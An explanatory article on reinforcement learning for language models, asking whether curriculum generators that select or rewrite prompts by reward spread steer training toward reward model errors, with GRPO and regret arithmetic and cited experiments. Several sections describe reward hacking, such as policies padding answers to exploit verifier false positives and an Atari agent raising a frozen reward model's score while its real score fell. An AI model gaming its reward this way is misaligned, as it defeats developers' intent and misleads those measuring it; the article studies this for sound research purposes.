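# Can curriculum generators steer training toward reward model blind spots?

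## What are curriculum generators and reward model blind spots?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring system gives that output a number called the reward, and an update makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a first stage of training on text, to improve a model's mathematics, code and behavior in conversation. In the simplest setup, the prompts the model answers in each round come from a fixed list, in random order. A curriculum generator instead selects, rewrites or creates prompts based on how well the model is currently doing.

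The measured reward is usually an imperfect estimate of the true reward, the score a response would get if someone could measure it exactly as the designer intends. A blind spot is a set of prompts and responses on which the measured reward differs systematically from the true reward. Curriculum generators use measured rewards to choose the prompts the model trains on next, so errors in the rewards can affect both which prompts are chosen and what the model learns from them.

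### One training step

The policy is the language model being trained, and a rollout is one response sampled from it for a prompt. Many current methods compare several rollouts of the same prompt. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes these group-relative methods as a dominant class. This approach goes back to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematics model.

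A GRPO step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy samples a group of rollouts, 64 of them in the case of *DeepSeekMath*. Then comes the scoring, either by a reward model, which is a learned model that stands in for human judgement, or by a verifier, which marks each response right or wrong. The training program converts the scores into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

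Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model keep the policy from changing abruptly.

If a group of four rollouts has rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 0.75, and dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.43. The rewarded rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. This calculation follows *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026), which divides by the group size. *OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions differ. Dividing by three instead of four gives advantages of 1.5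 and −0.5. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, which is why many curriculum generators look for prompts with mixed rewards.

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the rewarded rollout deserved its reward. Suppose the verifier accepted a wrong answer by mistake, and one of the three rollouts that scored zero was correct. The advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58, so the update moves the policy toward the wrong answer and away from the right one. Basic GRPO also applies a rollout's single advantage to every token (word or fragment of a word) in it, so any phrase or format that caused the verifier's mistake becomes more likely too. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives".

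### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Many requests have no answer key. For these, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write it as

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

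with x for the prompt, y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the other and r for the score. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preference either way. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula.

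Only differences between scores enter the formula. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt therefore leaves the fit unchanged. So a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show that the first prompt got the better response. This ambiguity does not affect group-relative training, because subtracting the group mean removes the constant.

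Reward models have a second kind of freedom, which GRPO does not protect against. They are fitted only to the pairs that people compared, so their scores on prompts and responses unlike those depend on how the network happens to generalise. To test how much these scores can vary, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of summaries and of dialogue, the accuracy of the 25 varied with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 sampled responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Disagreement on summaries grew further during reinforcement learning. Because all 25 fitted the data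 about equally well, the data cannot have determined the scores on which they disagreed.

Optimization makes this worse than random inaccuracy would be. Liu and colleagues explain that a trained policy produces responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, and that training favours those that score highest. This gives an advantage to responses that the reward model overrates.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the responses change during training, but the set of prompts doesn't. A curriculum generator can change the prompts too, and the evidence on seeds and drifting responses does not directly measure the effect of that. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. It found that reward models trained on a weaker model's preference labels could look successful on familiar data and still fail to transfer to other preference datasets. It is less clear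 how far this applies to reward models trained on human labels.

### Other sources of reward

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the learned score with a rule-based verifier. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a key, and unit tests run the program the policy wrote. The reward is 1 or 0. The verifier's mistakes have traceable causes, such as an error in the key, a format the checker cannot parse, or a bug that no test covers.

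Rubric judges score responses on tasks where quality is too loosely defined to check with a rule. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria for a prompt, such as factual correctness and tone. A language model applies the criteria, and its verdict becomes the reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites studies in which single judges showed substantial biases toward a response's position or length and gave different scores with different random seeds. Gupta and Joshi distinguish these judge errors from errors in the rubric itself, because a better judge can't fix a rubric that lists the wrong criteria.

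Training can even work without an answer key or a judge. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had the policy answer each question 64 times and treated the most frequent answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. Rollouts that matched it earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2%.

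Majority voting fails on questions where the policy's most common answer is wrong. If 30 of 64 rollouts give the same wrong answer, 20 give the right one and the rest are scattered, the 30 earn the reward and the 20 do not. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the wrong answer then gains a larger share of the vote each round. The majority vote shifts with every update because the votes come from the policy, whereas a reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains against it.

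### What counts as a blind spot

Suppose a marker correcting mathematics homework crosses out a pupil's answer of 0.5 because the key gives 1/2. This is a false negative, because the marker has rejected a correct answer. (Gupta and Joshi use the same numbers to show how a checker that matches text can go wrong.) The marker also has no time to follow long proofs, so any proof that fills two pages gets full marks and anything shorter gets low marks. When a two-page proof with a gap in its reasoning gets full marks, that is a false positive. Proof questions are this marker's blind spot because the errors there follow a pattern, unlike an occasional slip of the pen.

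Pupils who work for marks will learn some mathematics at first, but once they notice the two-page rule, they start padding. This is reward hacking, behaviour that earns the measured reward without doing what the designer intended. Marks keep rising while understanding levels off and then declines. This is overoptimization, training that keeps raising the measured reward after the true reward has stopped rising or begun to fall. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports an early demonstration with a real system, in which a reward model trained for Atari video games was frozen and a new agent was trained against it from scratch. The agent scored increasingly well according to the reward model, while its actual game score plummeted.

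Gupta and Joshi give more exact definitions. The false positive rate is the probability of a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0, and the false negative rate is the probability of a reward of 0 when the true reward is 1. An error is random if, given the true reward, it is independent of the prompt and the response, and systematic if it depends on a property of the response, such as a keyword or format. They call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce responses with that property often enough for training to reinforce it. Reward models output a score on a continuous scale instead of accepting or rejecting a response, so the nearest equivalent of a false positive is scoring a worse response above a better one.

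These definitions all depend on what the designer intends, which the designer has to decide. For example, a correct final answer reached through faulty reasoning is a success if only the answer matters, but a false positive if the reasoning matters too.

### Selecting, rewriting and creating prompts

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) separates pruning, which keeps the informative part of an existing pool of data, from synthesis, which enlarges the pool. For blind spots, it helps to split synthesis further into rewriting old prompts and creating new ones, because the two differ in how far they can move training away from familiar prompts.

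A prompt selector only picks or weights prompts that already exist, which changes how often training uses each one. Because the prompts already exist, a developer could in principle inspect all of them before training. The selector in *Manifold Bandits* arranges the prompts into a tree, using the policy's internal representations to group similar problems. It then favours branches where rollouts of the same prompt have received widely differing rewards, while spreading its choices across types of problem.

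*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) presents eva, a method that rewrites prompts as well as selecting them. Eva samples several responses to each prompt and measures the gap between the best score and the average score (or the worst score, in the version that trains on a fixed batch of responses). This gap estimates regret, or how far the policy falls short of the best reward obtainable on that prompt. Prompts with a large gap are more likely to be sampled, and a language model then writes variations on the sampled prompts. Ye and colleagues assume that the reward comes from an oracle, a scorer without error, but their experiments by default use ArmoRM-8B, a learned reward model. When such a model overrates a response, the gap widens just as it would for a truly better response.

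Other systems create their tasks from scratch, or nearly so. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes coding tasks and solves them. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) has a separate teacher model write problems and refine them over several turns, using summaries of the student's performance. In R-Zero, a challenger writes questions and a solver attempts them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps that loop but shows the challenger some human examples and filters for tasks of medium difficulty. Newly written tasks have no human answer key, so these systems also need a source of reward. *Absolute Zero* gets it by running the code, while R-Zero uses answers that the model generates along with the questions.

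### Two claims in one question

Suppose the teacher in the homework example chooses next week's exercises by how widely the marks varied this week. Proof questions will rank high because padded proofs got full marks and short ones did not. Fractions may rank just as high because only half the class has understood them. The teacher cannot tell from the marks alone whether the variation comes from padding or from differences in understanding.

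The worry about curriculum generators contains two claims that need separate evidence. The reliability claim is that rewards are less reliable on the prompts a generator selects than on the prompts it passes over. Testing it requires comparing measured rewards with true rewards on both sets at the same stage of training. The harm claim is that training on the selected prompts produces a policy with lower true reward than training on an unselected set. Testing it requires two complete training runs and a trustworthy measurement of each final policy's true reward.

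The reliability claim can hold without the harm claim. Gupta and Joshi's analysis shows that random errors multiply the learning signal by one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. Suppose both rates are 10% on selected prompts and 5% on the others, giving factors of 0.8 and 0.9. Suppose also that the policy produces both good and bad rollouts on 90 of every 100 selected prompts, but on only 40 of every 100 unselected ones. If each such prompt counts as one unit of signal before errors, 100 selected prompts yield 0.8 × 90 = 72 units and 100 unselected prompts yield 0.9 × 40 = 36, so the selected prompts are still better for training despite their higher error rates. This calculation doesn't apply if the errors are exploitable, because the policy can learn to produce them. Its true performance may then stall or collapse, even if the initial error rate is low.

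Curriculum training can also make a policy worse for reasons unrelated to blind spots. McKenzie and colleagues warn that selecting problems for the strongest immediate learning signal can narrow the range a policy trains on, which could weaken it on other problems even if every reward were correct. An experiment that finds a worse policy after curriculum training therefore needs another run with the same selection method and accurate rewards before anyone can attribute the damage to the reward model.

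## Why do prompt selectors favour high reward variance or high advantage?

When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the group leaves the policy unchanged. Such groups are common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, attempt 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems eight times each before any reinforcement learning. The model failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the problems and passed all eight on 17.1%. A developer who samples prompts at random therefore wastes about half of the rollouts at the start of training. Generating rollouts is often the part of training that takes the most compute, so developers have a strong incentive to find the other half of the prompts and train on those.

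### The case for a pass rate near one half

Let p be the pass rate, the probability that a rollout for a given prompt earns a reward of 1 instead of 0. The chance that all G rollouts in a group get the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, that is 0.8% for a pass rate of 0.5, 43% for 0.9 and 92% for 0.99.

Groups with mixed rewards also differ in how strongly they push the policy. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the mean of r² is p, just like the mean of r. The reward variance is therefore

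Var(r) = mean(r²) − mean(r)² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

This peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, falls to 0.09 at pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and reaches zero at both ends. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a rollout's advantage is simply r_i − mean(r), so the mean squared advantage of a group is

(1/G) × Σ (r_i − mean(r))²

which is the definition of the group's reward variance. Looking for large squared advantages and looking for high reward variance are thus the same thing.

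*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards. The paper derives that a prompt's expected squared gradient, a measure of how strongly it changes the policy's parameters, is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's pass rate. Prompts with pass rates closest to one half are therefore the best choice if the aim is to make the largest update per batch.

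In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation removes much of this difference. The group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 had advantages of 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The squares of these advantages average 1, as they do in every mixed group. Absolute advantages still vary, and Koyluoglu proves that their sum is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With eight rollouts, the sum is 4.9 if one passes and 7.5 if four pass. The group with one success thus gets about two thirds of the total absolute advantage of the evenly split group, although its reward variance is less than half as high. By this measure, avoiding groups with equal rewards matters more than hitting a pass rate of exactly one half.

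### Signal and noise

A large push is only useful if it points in the right direction. Training estimates the gradient from a handful of rollouts, and the estimate changes with the rollouts that happen to come up. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, compare the two using a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance of its estimate. For a sufficiently smooth objective, they show that one update improves the expected reward by at least

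½ × |gradient|² × (1 − 1/SNR)

When the ratio is below 1, this guarantee is negative, so it does not ensure any improvement. They prove that with N rollouts and a pass rate of p, the ratio is less than 4N × p(1 − p) whenever p is below one quarter or above three quarters. With 24 rollouts and a pass rate of 1%, the limit is 0.95.

The proof justifies skipping prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves, but it doesn't show that a pass rate of 0.5 is better than one of 0.3. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* addresses intermediate pass rates by proving that the variance of success sets a lower bound on the expected improvement. Choosing prompts of intermediate difficulty maximizes that bound, but the prompts with the highest bound may not produce the largest actual improvement.

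SPEED-RL generates four to eight rollouts per prompt and drops the prompt if all pass or all fail. Only the remaining prompts get the rest of their 24 rollouts. With four screening rollouts, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 is kept 87.5% of the time and one with a pass rate of 0.1 is kept 34% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report reaching a target accuracy 3.3 times faster on average across several mathematics benchmarks, with individual speed-ups between 1.1 and 6.1 times. Their preprint has carried a notice since September 2025 that they are investigating an issue and that the results may change.

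They also prove that this screening doesn't change the goal of training, because a policy that passes every prompt every time remains optimal. But a policy passes a prompt when the verifier accepts its answer, so the proof offers no protection if the verifier is wrong.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A verifier gives rewards of 0 or 1, whereas a reward model's scores can be close together or far apart. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish this spread from accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the right order. If a reward model ranks three responses correctly but scores them 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, its accuracy is perfect, but the policy can learn almost nothing from scores this close together.

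The reason is visible in the gradient for a prompt x, which is the average over responses y of (r − mean(r)) × ∇log π(y | x). The last factor is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make y more likely. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, gives

|gradient| ≤ √Var(r) × √mean(|∇log π(y | x)|²)

If the variance is small, the gradient is small, no matter how well the scores rank the responses. Razin and colleagues call this a flat objective and show that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient, so the policy can't escape the flat region quickly. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3). A thousandfold drop in V makes this lower bound ten times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and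 the score used in training.

In a simplified setting where every response has its own adjustable parameter, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly can raise it quickly. This happens when the inaccurate model scores a single good response far above all others, so the policy moves toward that response regardless of how the rest are ranked.

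Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using ArmoRM, the reward model that eva uses, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and it raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall, which they attribute to reward hacking.

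The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem that variance matters more than accuracy. Among the five trained reward models, the one with the highest variance was also the best at ranking the policy's own responses (66.0% correct, against 58.7% for the one with the lowest variance). It was less accurate only on responses from an existing dataset. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. In a separate comparison of publicly available reward models, the model that produced the highest variance for every policy also produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the rise did not carry over to the true reward.

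Razin and colleagues varied the reward model and kept the prompts fixed, whereas a prompt selector changes the prompts instead. Their bound still applies, because V is an average over prompts and a selector can raise it by choosing prompts with a wide spread of rewards. The bound shows that low variance slows training, but it doesn't imply that high variance raises the true reward.

### How eva selects and rewrites prompts

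Ye and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed Eva, which applies the same idea to open-ended requests. It selects prompts with probability proportional to the gap between the best score and the worst or average one, then rewrites them to be more demanding or broader. The policy answers the prompts and the reward model scores the answers. In the version using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, the policy learns to prefer the best-scoring answer to the worst.

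Ye and colleagues justify targeting regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best possible policy, by describing training as a game. A creator looks for the prompts with the highest regret, and a solver tries to reduce it. At equilibrium, under mild assumptions, no similar policy has lower worst-case regret than the solver. This is attractive when developers don't know which prompts users will send. Targeting regret also steers the creator away from impossible prompts, which would produce low rewards but have zero regret because the best possible policy would fail on them too. Work on simulated environments had already used regret in this way.

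The best possible policy isn't available, so eva uses the best sampled response in its place. This makes its estimate too low if none of the samples is good. An overrated answer would make the estimate too high, but the assumption that the reward model is an oracle rules this out.

### What the Arena-Hard comparison can support

Ye and colleagues first trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with DPO on 10,000 prompts. They then ran one round of eva with different ways of weighting the prompts. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are the percentage of the time a judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference model's. The AlpacaEval figures here correct for the judge's preference for long answers. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

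| Weight used to choose prompts for rewriting | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, before eva | 51.6 | 8.66 | 55.01 |
| Equal weights | 57.5 | 8.71 | 53.43 |
| Reward variance | 54.8 | 8.66 | 54.58 |
| Average reward | 58.5 | 8.76 | 55.01 |
| Inverse of average reward | 56.7 | 8.79 | 55.04 |
| Inverse of best minus worst | 52.3 | 8.64 | 53.84 |
| Best minus second best | 60.0 | 8.86 | 55.96 |
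| Best minus average | 60.0 | 8.85 | 56.01 |
| Best minus worst (default) | 60.1 | 8.90 | 55.35 |

Another round of training on rewritten prompts with equal weights adds 5.9 points on Arena-Hard, and the default weighting adds a further 2.6, so most of the improvement does not depend on how prompts are selected. Training on prompts selected by the gap, without rewriting them, scored 55.3.

Weighting prompts by reward variance scored 5.3 points below weighting by the best–worst gap and 2.7 below equal weights, which is puzzling because variance and the gap are closely related. If the gap between the best and worst of n rewards is d, their variance must lie between d²/(2n) and d²/4. Variance grows with the square of the gap, so if one prompt has three times the gap of another and a similar pattern of rewards, weighting by the gap makes it three times as likely to be drawn, while weighting by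 variance makes it nine times as likely. Variance weighting could therefore concentrate training on too few prompts, but this alone is not a convincing explanation, because Ye and colleagues also tried taking the prompts with the largest gaps, which concentrates training too, and this scored 59.5.

The difference could also be partly chance. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts. If each is a win or loss, the standard error is about 2.2 points for one score and about 3.1 for the difference between two independent scores. The error from sampling prompts is probably smaller because all versions answer the same ones, but this calculation leaves out variation between training runs. The comparison lists one score per weighting, with no error bars or number of seeds. On AlpacaEval 2.0, variance scores 1.2 points above equal weights, the reverse of their order on Arena-Hard. However, three different gap measures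 scored within 0.1 points of each other on Arena-Hard, which would be a surprising coincidence if scores varied by several points from run to run. The results favour gaps over variance, but they are too limited to establish that variance is worse than no selection.

The overall benefit of eva is better supported. It raised the Arena-Hard score by 3.2 to 8.5 points with four training methods, and in each case it did at least as well as a further round of training on new prompts, most of them written by people.

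It is harder to tell how much of this is a gain in true reward, because the benchmarks are also scored by a model, a version of GPT-4. If the judge and the reward model share a bias, a policy that exploits it will appear to improve. On AlpacaEval, for example, eva's win rate rose by 3.9 points, from 51.7% to 55.5%, but by only 0.3 points after correcting for length. The Arena-Hard win rates do not include this correction.

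Ye and colleagues also found that eva's gains grew with the quality of the reward model. They tested two reward models that score single responses and two that compare pairs, and within each type the better model led to a larger gain on AlpacaEval. We would expect this if scoring errors lead to worse prompt selection. However, the same reward model supplies the rewards for training, so a better one would help even if it selected the same prompts.

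Eva's prompts also drift away from the original ones. Over three rounds, their average complexity, as rated by another language model, rose from 2.9 to 4.0 out of 5, and the mix shifted toward mathematics and coding. Ye and colleagues warn that eva can generate prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model would need repeated retraining. They left this to future work.

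### How much selection helps in later experiments

Koyluoglu's selector predicts which prompts will have mixed rewards before generating any rollouts for the batch. It sorts problems into nine bins by how many of the untrained policy's eight attempts passed. For each bin, it estimates the standard deviation of the rewards and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. To fill each place in the batch, it draws a random value for every bin, based on the bin's estimate and uncertainty, and takes a problem from the bin with the highest value. This technique, Thompson sampling, mostly picks bins whose rewards have recently varied widely, but occasionally returns to bins whose estimates have become uncertain.

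Koyluoglu compared this with random selection for ten combinations of prompts per batch and rollouts per prompt, using two seeds and tuning the learning rate separately for each method. Selection raised the best accuracy on held-out problems from 41.6% to 42.9%, compared with 37.5% for the untrained policy. It helped in seven of the ten combinations, with an average gain of 0.64 points across all ten. In one of these setups, DAPO, which generates groups first and discards those with equal rewards, reached about the same accuracy but needed 2.1 times as many rollouts.

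These gains do not fit the simplest explanation, that selection helps by removing groups with equal rewards. Koyluoglu found zero correlation between the share of such groups removed and the size of the gain. With four prompts and 32 rollouts each, selection removed 96% of them and gained 0.9 points, whereas with 32 prompts and four rollouts each, it removed 57% and gained 2.1. The variety of difficulty within a batch predicted the gain much better, but deliberately increasing this variety helped far less than the correlation suggested. McKenzie and colleagues likewise conclude from their experiments that prioritizing difficulty alone is not enough for strong performance.

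*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small benefit in a larger test, with hypotheses fixed in advance and at least 54 seeds for each of two small models. The selector draws 24 candidate prompts, predicts the pass rate of each from the policy's internal state, and trains on the six closest to one half plus two others chosen at random. For the same number of generated tokens, it raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on the other. Choosing at random from the same candidates did not have this effect. But doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO came within half a point of the selector's results, so much of the selector's gain may come from larger updates early in training.

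Early gains can also disappear. Prompt Replay, Baroian and Berger's method, stores prompts with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75 and reuses them with fresh rollouts, starting with those closest to 0.5. Reused prompts can make up as much as three quarters of a batch. On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy initially rose faster than with ordinary training but then levelled off, and ordinary training caught up. In two of the three experiments, ordinary training ran for longer and levelled off about two points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect that they reused prompts too aggressively and that the policy overfitted to a small set. They did not repeat the runs with different seeds.

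They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a popular test model, did at least as well when they trained it on the same 32 prompts at every step as when they used the full set of 13,000. Other researchers had already found that Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards. An improvement on these models is therefore weak evidence that a selector found useful prompts. This caveat also applies to the SPEED-RL results, because Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on Qwen2.5-Math models.

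### Selection without an answer key

Open-ended requests have no pass rate to aim for. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho et al., 2026) instead uses a language model to compare two of the policy's rollouts for each prompt. If the model finds no difference in quality, it adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. The original request and its criteria stay in place, so the prompt becomes harder without changing its subject. The same model is also the judge during training, so prompts change when this judge sees no difference, whether or not one exists.

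Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 4,000 prompts and tested it on three instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. They also re-implemented eva, keeping its selection rule and rewriting instructions but replacing its reward model with rubrics. The average scores were:

| Training method | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 49.12 | 0.34 |
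| Original prompts with rubrics | 50.51 | 0.27 |
| Rewriting without regard to the policy | 50.24 | 0.27 |
| Eva | 51.04 | 0.40 |
| LLM-as-a-Tutor | 51.96 | 0.23 |

Eva's lead over training on the original prompts is half a point, about as large as the uncertainty in the difference. LLM-as-a-Tutor leads eva by 0.9 points, or about two standard errors. The standard errors come from repeating the evaluation five times and do not include variation between training runs. The re-implementation gives no sign of a gain as large as the one on Arena-Hard, but it is not a direct replication of eva's results, since the policy, rewards and benchmarks all differ.

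Koyluoglu also tried selection on an agent that researches financial questions and writes reports. A language model scored each report by the share of rubric criteria it met. Reports rarely received exactly the same score, so only 1.1% of groups had equal rewards. When Koyluoglu sorted the questions into five bins by average score, the standard deviation of the rewards was 0.07 in the hardest bin and between 0.11 and 0.13 in the other four. Reward variance depends only on the pass rate when a verifier gives pass or fail, but with partial credit it also depends on how the judge awards points, so a wide spread no longer identifies a question of medium difficulty. The selector therefore needed an added preference for questions with middling scores. In a single run, it matched the final score of random selection with 45% of the rollouts but did not exceed it.

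## When does a high spread of rewards reflect reward model error?

A wide spread of scores may come from real differences in quality or, as with the padded proofs, from errors. Write the measured reward of a rollout as r = t + e, where t is its true reward and e is the error. Over the rollouts of one prompt,

Var(r) = Var(t) + Var(e) + 2 Cov(t, e)

The covariance is positive if the reward model tends to overrate better responses and negative if it tends to overrate worse ones. A selector measures only the total on the left.

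Suppose the errors have nothing to do with quality, so the covariance is zero. On prompt A, the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the errors 0.3. On prompt B, the responses are almost equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but the errors have one of 1.2. The variances are

A: 1.0² + 0.3² = 1.09

B: 0.3² + 1.2² = 1.53

A selector that ranks prompts by variance picks B. With independent errors, the correlation between measured and true reward is the standard deviation of t divided by that of r, which is 0.96 for A and 0.24 for B. Real differences in quality make up 92% of the variance on A and 6% on B. These numbers are invented, so they don't show how common prompts like B are.

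### What the policy gains from each prompt

To see what the choice costs, take a simplified update that multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηr), where η is a small step size, and rescales the results to add up to one. The average measured reward then starts to rise at the rate Var(r), and the average true reward at the rate

Cov(r, t) = Var(t) + Cov(t, e)

This is 1.0 for A and 0.09 for B, so a step on B, the selected prompt, improves true reward about one-eleventh as much as a step on A. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, changes the figures to 0.96 and 0.07. In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, so these rates indicate only the direction and rough size of the effect.

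Errors that correlate with quality can do more or less harm than this. If a reward model exaggerates every real difference by half, the variance of its rewards is 2.25 times the true variance, but the ranking is perfect and the extra spread does no harm. If instead the errors on prompt B have a correlation of −0.5 with quality, the variance falls to 1.17 and Cov(r, t) becomes 0.09 − 0.18 = −0.09. The selector still picks B, because 1.17 is above A's 1.09, but training on B now lowers the true reward.

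### The gap between best and worst

Eva ranks prompts by the gap between the best and worst scores, which reward errors can widen as easily as real differences in quality. If eight equally good answers get independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best score is on average 2.85 above the worst and 1.42 above the mean. Sampling more answers makes the problem worse, because the expected gap between best and worst grows from 2.06 with four answers to 3.53 with sixteen.

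If quality is normally distributed too, the expected gap between the highest and lowest rewards among eight rollouts is 2.97 on prompt A and 3.52 on prompt B, so this measure also favours B. The expected difference in true quality between those two rollouts is 2.73 on A but only 0.21 on B. In the version of eva that trains on pairs, the policy would learn to prefer one response on B over another that is nearly as good.

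### Errors common to every rollout

Razin and colleagues point out that reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent rollouts. If a judge scores every answer to a legal question two points too low, these differences stay the same, and so do the variance and the gap between the best and worst rewards. The error therefore doesn't make the question more likely to be selected or teach the policy anything false. It matters only if the selector uses the average reward or the scale has a floor or ceiling. On such a scale, a harsh judge can push every answer to the lowest mark and hide real differences.

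Developers who check a judge by its overall correlation with reference scores can overestimate how well it compares responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all responses, the scores had a 0.47 correlation with reference scores. Most of this agreement was about which prompts got good answers overall. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Once Landesberg removed each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

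Group-relative training uses only what remains after removing that average, and 0.27 is much closer to prompt B than to prompt A. But the comparison is loose, because the four responses came from different models and instructions rather than one policy, and the reference scores also contain errors. Part of the weak correlation came from the scoring format. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of pairs tied. When Landesberg had it compare two responses directly, it captured 61% of the possible gain from choosing the better one, up from 21% with separate scores.

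*Poolwise* (2026) analyzes learned reward models in a similar way and reports that, on one dataset, five human ratings of each response accounted for 31% to 42% of the variance in scores within a prompt. Some of the remaining variance is not error, because raters are inconsistent and five ratings can't cover everything that makes a response good. Still, these measurements on real scores suggest that developers can't assume most of the spread within a prompt reflects quality.

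Rule-based verifiers also make the same error on many rollouts of a prompt. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors in the same group. By the usual formula for clustered samples, eight verdicts with this correlation give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Xin notes that some of the correlation may reflect prompt difficulty, because easy and hard prompts have different error rates.

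If a verifier rejects all eight answers to a prompt because it can't parse square roots, the rewards are equal and a selector skips the prompt, which might have been useful. But if half of the policy's answers are in a form the verifier can parse, the same fault produces four passes and four failures, and the prompt looks ideal for training.

### Random errors

A judge model may give the same response 6 points on one call and 8 on the next. Such errors add variance, but if they are equally large on every prompt, the ranking of prompts by variance doesn't change. They distort the selector's ranking when the judge is less consistent on some prompts than on others.

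Random errors don't favor any kind of response, so on average they don't push the policy in any particular direction. The main harm is wasted rollouts. GRPO doesn't shrink the individual updates, though, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even differences of a few hundredths. Discarding groups with equal rewards also doesn't help if scores are almost never exactly equal, as with Koyluoglu's research agent.

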